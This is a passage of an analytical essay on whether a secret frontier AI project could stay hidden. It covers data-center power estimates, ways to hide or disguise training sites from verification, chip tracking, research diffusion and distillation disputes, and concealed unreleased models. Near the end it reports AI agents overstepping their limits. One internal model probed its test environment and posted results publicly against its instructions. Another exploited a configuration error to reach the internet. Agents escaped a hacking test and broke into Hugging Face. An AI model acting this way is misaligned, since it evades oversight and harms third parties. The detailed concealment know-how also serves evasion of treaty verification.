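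The power estimates can also be checked against the Memphis site. The local utility had published a map showing one substation of 8 MW and another planned for 150 MW. A later photograph shows a third, about as big as the second, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. This matches the additional power that the utility had said xAI would get. Epoch's cooling model gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for the site, and the published capacity was 300 MW.

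Both companies would have had trouble fooling a rival who bought satellite photographs. Khazna overstated its progress, and photographs could also expose a company that understated it. But in each case the analyst already knew where the site was. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even a very large one can look like any other big building. Epoch also misses some data centers. It acknowledges that some are so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them, and that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

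### What a large training run needs

A secret developer would want to know whether a frontier training run fits inside that blind spot. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest estimate that Epoch published for any model in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, but a developer might get 40 percent of that in training, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips is

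5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power for 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses 150 MW for 100,000, or 1.5 kW each. At 1.3 kW each, 145,000 chips need about 190 MW, and cooling and other overhead bring the total to almost 250 MW.

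The table shows several ways to do this run if every site gets 40 percent of peak speed, which may be too high an estimate for Huawei's chips.

| Where the run takes place | H100-equivalents | Length of the run | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 13 days | 946 MW |
| About an eighth of Colossus 2 | 145,000 | 100 days | 123 MW |
| All of Horinger | 81,000 | 179 days | 170 MW |
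| Three sites with H100s | 48,000 each | 100 days | 63 MW each |
| 29 sites with H100s | 5,000 each | 100 days | 6 MW each |

Even with overhead, each of the three sites would need only about 82 MW. So a government that could link three such sites could do a 2025 frontier training run without using any site that Epoch would be likely to find. With newer hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, two sites would be enough, while Huawei's current chips would need about 300 MW for computing alone.

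No comparable estimate exists for the closed models of 2026. If their developers used several times as much compute, a secret rival would need several times as many chips and megawatts.

### Splitting the run among small sites

Training one model at several sites is called distributed training, and Google has trained Gemini models this way across several data centers. In the simplest form, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites regularly combine their updates to the weights. This form works well only if the connections between sites are fast, but researchers have found ways to let sites exchange updates less often, so that slower connections are enough.

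Splitting a training run across many sites takes extra time or extra chips. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 chips at 20 sites and assume, for illustration, that it needs 30 percent more chip time than a run in one place. At that rate, a 100-day run on 145,000 chips would need either 188,000 chips or 130 days. A government could easily afford the extra chips, but an extra month matters if it expects a head start of only three or four months.

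Small data centers are hard to recognize. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs large chillers or a row of cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of the very large ones have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of the rest do. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, all the equipment fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

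Another researcher's program for sorting satellite images gave similar results. In its test, it recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, and deciding whether one photograph shows a data center is much easier than searching a country for one. That difference probably explains why Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about finding 10 MW sites than Epoch is about finding 80 MW sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume at first that nobody is hiding anything. If someone is, they think outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

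Electricity records are less useful for finding data centers of this size. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Data centers draw power unusually steadily, day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold-storage warehouses and some factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 MW.

A run at 29 sites needs electricians, guards, technicians and a data connection at each one. The workers add to the number of people who could give something away, even if few of them know what the sites are for.

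### Disguised, buried or underwater

A developer could also keep the chips together and hide the data center. Teague and colleagues compare three ways to do this and think the easiest is to disguise it as an ordinary industrial building. The equipment arrives in normal shipments, nobody wonders why people go in and out, and there is little unusual construction to photograph. The disguise costs little extra, but the building still needs far more power and cooling than its supposed business would. The obvious ways to detect it are to analyze the grid, photograph the roof, and check whether the factory makes anything.

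An underground site, such as an old mine, hides the computers better. Digging takes time and money, but the builder can pass it off as mining or civil engineering. Technicians can still walk in and replace parts. However, the site has to get rid of 250 MW of heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that someone hiding a data center could pump the heat into a large body of water. The paper also considers infrared cameras promising for finding hidden sites, so venting the heat into the air would be risky.

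Putting a data center underwater would hide its heat. Microsoft sank a capsule with 864 servers off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, and the servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of those on land. According to Teague and colleagues, a training run on 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 larger capsules. Currents of ordinary strength would spread the heat so well that the sea surface would warm by less than it varies naturally. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to detect the capsules, which usually means inside the territorial waters of the country hiding them.

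Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a data center on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, for example by unplugging a connector and plugging it back in. Nobody can do that in a sealed capsule underwater, so the developer would have to install many spare parts and connections in advance. The ships that lay the cables would also give the project away. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables, and outsiders can track most of them. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state that cared more about hiding than about cost or speed would choose this route.

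### Power from outside the grid

A secret site could avoid the public grid by using naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Two or three of the larger ones could supply the example run. But reactors are expensive and need specialized crews, and a navy that gave up several would have to account for the missing ships.

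Gas turbines are faster to install, as xAI found in Memphis, but they have tall exhaust stacks and need a steady supply of fuel. A builder could also put the data center inside a power plant so that the electricity never reaches the grid. Wasil and colleagues list this as a way to evade energy monitoring.

Analyzing the grid would not directly reveal a data center powered off the grid, but it might show a power plant delivering less electricity than it should. Economists have made a similar comparison between China's energy use and its official growth figures to check whether the growth was real. To find a data center powered by a reactor or a private gas plant, a rival would depend more on photographs, fuel deliveries and human sources.

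### Following the chips

Verification researchers study whether data centers could be hidden because governments may one day agree to limit frontier AI and would then want to detect violations. Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on tracking chips rather than data centers, since a state that already has the chips could probably hide 5,000 of them at a time.

Chips are easier to track because few companies supply them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Under the draft treaty, chip makers and distributors would give each country's authorities full sales records for the previous few years, and international inspectors could check samples.

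Existing chips are the bigger problem. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in the world to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The example run would need about a seventh of those, or 145,000. The missing chips are probably scattered among many small owners, which makes a hidden cluster of that size less likely, but analysts cannot rule it out from the records. A state could also use shell companies, older chips or chips it makes itself.

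These records also help some governments more than others. The US government can ask Nvidia who bought its chips, and the Chinese government can ask Huawei, but each would need spies or a treaty to see the other's records. An American project could therefore probably hide its chips more easily from China than from Congress.

### Asking people

A large hidden site has many people around it, and some of them may talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. In 2018 the commission awarded $83 million to three insiders who had revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch misused customers' money. A government running a secret site could cut its workers off from anyone they might report to, so the researchers also propose regular in-person interviews.

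Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what a country does with its AI chips. Three use hardware, in the form of security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They think these three could start with little preparation, while the hardware still needs a lot of research. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

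Most of these methods require the other country's consent, and no agreement provides it. For now, a rival looking for a secret data center has to rely on photographs, trade data, energy data and spies.

### Hiding the use of a known building

Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers and checking how known ones are used as separate problems. A secret developer has to evade only one of these checks. If nobody can tell what a known data center is computing, the developer does not need to hide its chips in a cavern or spread them across many warehouses.

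A satellite photograph can show that a data center's fans are turning, but not whether the chips inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or running a classified job. Epoch acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it and how much, because AI companies sometimes keep their rental agreements secret. Similarly, ChinaTalk says that without rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers, the US government cannot know what Chinese users do with their compute.

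Power use would not reliably reveal a hidden training run either. The 96 sites now in Epoch AI's database have a total capacity of 19.6 GW, including cooling, and their average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of that. The difference between 60 and 80 percent is about 3.9 GW, or 16 times what the example run needs. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell a training run from other work by its power use alone, especially if the operator is trying to disguise it.

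The spending would be easy to hide too. At $2 an hour, renting 145,000 H100s for 100 days costs about $700 million, or roughly $210 million a month. Anthropic's bill from SpaceXAI alone will be about 15 times that, so an investor reading the accounts would not notice the extra cost.

Commercial data centers could give a secret run good cover against outsiders, but its purpose would also have to be hidden from the people working inside. If faults grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 145,000 H100s would be interrupted about every 20 minutes, and technicians would be fixing connections around the clock. They would know that someone was running a very large job, but that is normal at a site that Anthropic or OpenAI rents, and they would not need to know whether the model was meant for customers or for an intelligence agency.

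The landlord learns more, including how many chips the customer has, when they arrived and how heavily they are used. SpaceXAI, which rents chips to Anthropic, also develops competing models, so a direct rival may have this information. Contracts can forbid the landlord to use it, but its managers would still know it. Anthropic could, however, hide the purpose of a run by mixing it with its ordinary work.

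Sharing a building with other companies is riskier. More than 90 percent of public data centers, with about a fifth of global computing capacity, rent space to several companies at once, according to Lawfare. An American company could be training its best model next to a Chinese tenant that Chinese law requires to help the intelligence services. The main danger is theft of the model's weights, more than discovery of the training run, and a government could avoid it by using a whole building itself.

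Taking over a whole data center for a secret project might draw attention if the usual technicians lost access and guards appeared at the door. The best way to hide the project would be to change nothing visible and tell only the engineers who run the job, their managers and whoever assigns the chips. Researchers whose own experiments had to wait would still ask who was using the machines.

This kind of cover also works only up to a certain size. A run that uses an eighth of one site can pass as ordinary business. The 7.4 GW that Berg and Ho calculate for a national project is more than a third of the combined capacity of all 96 sites, and no company could set that much aside without its customers noticing.

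## How fast research ideas spread

A developer that hides a training run among the ordinary jobs of a commercial data center can still lose its advantage, even without a spy or a careless employee, if another laboratory has the same idea. Such a rediscovery can determine *r*, the first section's term for the month in which a rival reaches the same point on its own.

The more groups look for a method, the sooner one of them is likely to find it. If each group independently has a 10 percent chance of finding it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two groups (1 − 0.9^2) and 88 percent with 20 (1 − 0.9^20). These figures are only illustrative, because real laboratories read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their searches are not independent. But well over a dozen companies now train large language models, and most are trying to improve them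 in similar ways.

### What companies publish

AI companies used to publish their best ideas. In 2017 Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models, and anyone could use it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of texts in its training data.

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's design, hardware, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. Most of the report's roughly 100 pages covered test results and risks. Anthropic and Google have since disclosed similarly little about their best models.

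The leading American companies still publish a lot in 2026, but mainly about what their models can do, how they behave in safety tests and what might go wrong. This makes the compute used in their training runs harder to estimate. Epoch AI, which collects data on training runs, has confident estimates for two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, but it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative and has no estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

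Chinese developers explain much more about their models than closed laboratories do. DeepSeek's papers describe its models' designs, including a way to store less data while a model writes its answer, and report failed experiments. The developers say much less about their training data. Closed laboratories can use these papers while publishing little themselves, much as Northrop used Ufimtsev's published theory for its stealth aircraft.

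### How far behind the followers are

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is the closest proxy for how long a method stays secret, which nobody can observe directly. That lag has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch resampled the test results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples.

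That rule is generous, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. The average difference in scores, 8 points, also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent almost seven months of progress.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first used 70 tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

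In the second test, AISI placed models in simulated computer networks. Attacking one network took 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the gap in hacking skills seems to have narrowed.

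Most other estimates are longer. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result on hacking.

| Who measured | What they measured | Lag behind the closed frontier |
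|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4, overall | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |

DeepSeek and CAISI judged the same family of models, and each had an interest in the result. The choice of tests probably also explains much of the difference between their assessments. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and Epoch acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

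Even eight months is a short time to develop a competitive model. A large training run takes about three months, so a follower that started from nothing when the leader released its model would have had one to five months to work out the method, test it and finish the product. Some followers must already have been working on similar ideas.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of what are now called reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. Earlier models began answering right away, but OpenAI had trained o1 to first write out a long chain of thought, in which it could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which means letting a model attempt problems and rewarding it for good results, and published charts showing that scores rose with more training and more time to think. But it hid the raw chains of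 thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Ten weeks after OpenAI previewed a reasoning model, DeepSeek previewed its own, and Alibaba followed within days. On January 20, 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Open-weight developers had needed 16 months to match GPT-4, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* identifies Meta's Llama 3 405B as the model that did so.

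The central method was simple enough to describe in a paragraph. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks which are right. If *r* is the reward for one answer, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong, DeepSeek scores that answer against the rest of the group:

A = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Over very many attempts, the model learned to write longer solutions and check its own work without being shown worked examples of either.

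DeepSeek also explained which approaches had not worked for it, including a search method used in board-game programs, which saved other laboratories some expensive experiments. Within days, a graduate student at Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for less than $30.

### Rediscovery, reading and copying

A follower can rediscover a method, read about it or distill it from a finished model. All three probably played some part in the spread of reasoning models.

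DeepSeek published its scoring rule in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it already had part of the method. In September it learned from OpenAI mainly that the approach worked and was worth a large investment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had done it. Epoch also reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

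A better-documented case comes from biology. Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, in seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, and the team may have used less than half as much compute as DeepMind.

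Published work also spreads ideas, but Epoch doubts that it helps small laboratories much more than large ones. Large laboratories read the same papers and can run more experiments to test them.

Distillation is the only one of the three that requires access to the leader's product. DeepSeek demonstrated it with its own model, R1, by training smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen on 800,000 examples that R1 had written. The results, which Epoch collects, depended heavily on the size of the smaller model. On problems from an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

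Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, though not ten times less. A distilled model may do well on the tests it was trained for and worse elsewhere, and it probably needs its own reinforcement learning to become good at reasoning. Rivals also cannot distill a model they have no access to, so keeping a model internal leaves them only the two slower routes.

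### The accusations of distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and AI Frontiers mentions OpenAI's suggestion that R1 drew on o1. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its web data contained text written by OpenAI models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have copied it from o1's answers.

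In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

The most prominent dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released on July 16, 2026. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said Moonshot had used large-scale distillation to target Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, he also said Moonshot had an internal platform for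 switching quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

Users had already shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research, tested K3 and found that it did this in a significant share of its answers. This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because a model can pick up the habit from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web.

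Other researchers objected that the US government had not shown its evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot also had only a few weeks to use Fable 5 before K3 came out, because Fable 5 went on sale in June and was offline for 18 days that month. That would have been enough time for some late training but not for the main run, although Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

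In September Anthropic reported that Moonshot had secretly sent customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such questions in one case. It also found 5,380 fake accounts, most of them tied to Singapore and Japan. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation the same month, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China's commerce ministry had earlier said that such charges had no factual or legal basis.

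Account records are better evidence than a model's confusion about its name, but they come from the accusers, and outsiders cannot check them. They can show that someone collected the answers, but not how much of K3's ability came from those answers.

Evidence shows that distillation is common in China, but not that it amounts to theft. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that companies had built software to automate distillation and that Beijing encouraged it, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is generally legal, and developers elsewhere use it too. Chinese officials told the Commerce Department in July that it was a standard technique, and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft.

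A delay at Z.ai after American companies got better at blocking distillation may be the best clue to how much distillation matters. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, distillation was saving Z.ai time. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, and new American limits on chips arrived in the same month.

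### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

The closest precedent for outsiders independently discovering a secret method comes from code-making. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, and distributing keys safely was a huge task for an army. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proved in an internal paper that this was unnecessary. The recipient could publish a key for locking messages and keep the key for unlocking them secret.

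Ellis could not find a mathematical function that worked this way. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973, reportedly in a single evening. It relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while working out the primes from the product is very hard. In the version that later became standard, the recipient publishes a product *N* and a number *e*, and keeps a number *d* secret. The sender turns a message *m* into a code *c*, and the recipient turns it back:

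c = remainder of m^e divided by N

m = remainder of c^d divided by N

If the primes are 3 and 11, *N* is 33, and *e* = 3 goes with *d* = 7. To encrypt the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and anyone who could find them from *N* could calculate *d*.

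In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ shared the work with the NSA, its American counterpart, but did not use it because the equipment of the time was too slow for the calculations.

Meanwhile, a few academics were working on the same problem, unaware of this work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public keys in November 1976, along with the method Williamson had found. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had separately reached a similar idea. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same function as Cocks. *Scientific American* described it that August and told readers they could write to MIT for the paper.

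American officials then tried to restrict research the government did not own. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, that publishing papers on codes might violate arms export rules. MIT stopped mailing its paper for several months. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' results himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend. Nobody went to court, and in 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules against such papers would be unconstitutional.

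The Patent Office put a secrecy order on a device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, under the Invention Secrecy Act. It lifted the order within months, after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked for new legal powers but eventually settled for a system in which researchers could choose to submit papers for review.

GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret until December 1997, and as far as anyone knows, nothing leaked to academics. Outsiders still found Cocks's function only 41 months after he did, and published Ellis's idea just under seven years after he had it. GCHQ never used its head start, so *u* never ended and GCHQ gained nothing from nearly perfect secrecy.

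Only a handful of people outside governments were working on cryptography in the early 1970s. Hundreds or thousands of people would be looking for a comparable idea in AI, so it should stay secret for less time.

### Why some methods may last longer

Cryptography also has a method that outsiders took much longer to find. In 1974 IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and built their cipher to resist it. The NSA already knew of the method and asked them to keep it quiet. Academics published it only in 1990.

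AI laboratories may be keeping similar discoveries secret. Outsiders know about the ideas that spread, and a company has no reason to mention one that did not. The lags also run from one model's release to another's, so they exclude any time a company kept its model private before releasing it.

Copying does not seem to replace research either. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. They would need fewer experiments if they could simply copy the leaders' methods. Part of what they lack may be the many small adjustments that make a large run work, which are harder to infer from a finished model than one big idea. Experience helps with these adjustments. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for how well Z.ai's small model performs is long practice, since its developers have been building this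 line of models since 2021.

A lab that knows a method still needs the chips to use it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A shortage of chips holds a laboratory back much as a lack of manufacturing skill held back the Soviet Union in stealth. Unlike decades of manufacturing experience, however, chips can be rented. Moonshot, for example, trains its models on rented chips, mostly outside China.

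Since November 19, 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licenses for certain overseas data centers that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects American efforts to block distillation to slow updates to existing models, and American limits on chips to constrain the large training runs behind new flagships, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

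If Chan is right, chips may protect an American lead for longer than secret methods do, at least until China can make enough chips of its own. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough capacity for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether their hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

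## Whether a finished model can be kept hidden

Ideas spread through papers, job changes and rediscovery, but a finished model is a file whose owner decides who may use it. If a company never offers the model to outsiders, rivals cannot distill it and may not know it exists. OpenAI and Anthropic already run models stronger than anything they sell. Their experience is the closest available test of the argument's third step, that a program without the conditions earlier secret programs had becomes known before the owner has used the head start.

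Three of the five secrets concern the finished model most directly: its existence, performance and weights. A spy could steal the weights of a model that the public has never heard of.

### The case for a secret model

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company could probably keep even AGI secret for a while. He guessed that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and expected company leaders to try to lengthen that gap once they had AGI.

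In Kokotajlo's scenario, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff know about the newest system. They use it to automate their research and quickly build stronger ones. They keep it secret because they fear that the public would be angry, competitors would speed up and the government would shut them down. Kokotajlo thinks they would still tell the White House, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, while one who already knew would treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

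He also thinks such a project would need fewer people than Dragonfly and Maven, which Google tried to keep quiet. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. Both became public in 2018, within about a year and a half of starting, and Google employees protested both. If AI systems had done most of the work, fewer people would have been able to object.

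Kokotajlo says he is not confident in all this. A company might have to train AGI on its conversations with millions of customers, which would be hard to conceal. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knows, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. So his argument is mainly about secrecy from the public, and it gives a government little reason to expect that it could surprise a rival.

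Others who worry about a secret "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, argue that secrecy would be easier if AI agents replaced most staff. The agents cannot go home or resign, and their owner can record everything they do and erase their memories. A small team could direct thousands of them and use others to watch the remaining employees' computers for signs of a leak. The company could pay for this by selling weaker models. A whistleblower might also struggle to convince anyone, because the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI.

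Skeptics answer that a company has little reason to hide a model if competitors sell something nearly as good. Secrecy would make sense only if AI suddenly became much better, which they doubt will happen. Others reply that progress can be steady inside a company and still look sudden from outside, if research speeds up while the company keeps releasing models at the old pace.

Employees can leak a secret project deliberately or by mistake, and AI agents can also expose it by pursuing their tasks in ways nobody expected. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, trained for long tasks, that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then opened a public request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its instructions had been to post the results on the company's internal chat, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν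 να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026). In September another internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026).

### How unreleased models became known

Companies have often revealed their unreleased models themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The students had taken the exams days earlier. OpenAI published the model's proofs but did not explain how it had trained the model, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score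 two days later, so OpenAI would have gained little by keeping quiet.

In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The model was more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI had just begun to release, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November, a mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, reportedly with help from an unreleased research version of Claude (Business Today, *Stop training new models*).

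Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that wrote it, so a proof is unusually good evidence of what a hidden model can do. But companies choose which results to publish. A rival who reads a proof does not learn how often the model failed, how much compute it used or how the company trained it.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had an internal "Model 2", which seemed stronger than Mythos 5, the most capable model it offered at the time. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), employees used both heavily for coding and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The company called it one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. Outsiders would probably not have heard of it without the report, and they still do not know when Anthropic trained it.

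The existence of Claude Mythos Preview became public by accident. In late March 2026, leaked material described it as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released*. Anthropic's publishing system made files public unless someone changed the setting, and nobody had. According to Natural 20's *Claude Mythos*, this exposed about 3,000 files, including an announcement that looked finished, days before an invitation-only meeting where the company planned to show the model to chief executives. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Anthropic blamed human error.

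Anthropic also said the model was very expensive to run, according to *AI 162*, a newsletter on the forum LessWrong, so outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to danger and how much to cost. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that after the company's April announcement, the White House asked it not to give more customers access. Officials seemed to worry that the wrong people would gain access to Mythos's hacking skills and that the government would have too little computing power for its own use.

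Another model became publicly known because it attacked a company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, according to the technical report it published in August. The agents had escaped from a hacking test, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. Accounts of the incident give few other details about the unreleased model. OpenAI might have kept it secret for longer if it had not had to explain the attack to Hugging Face.

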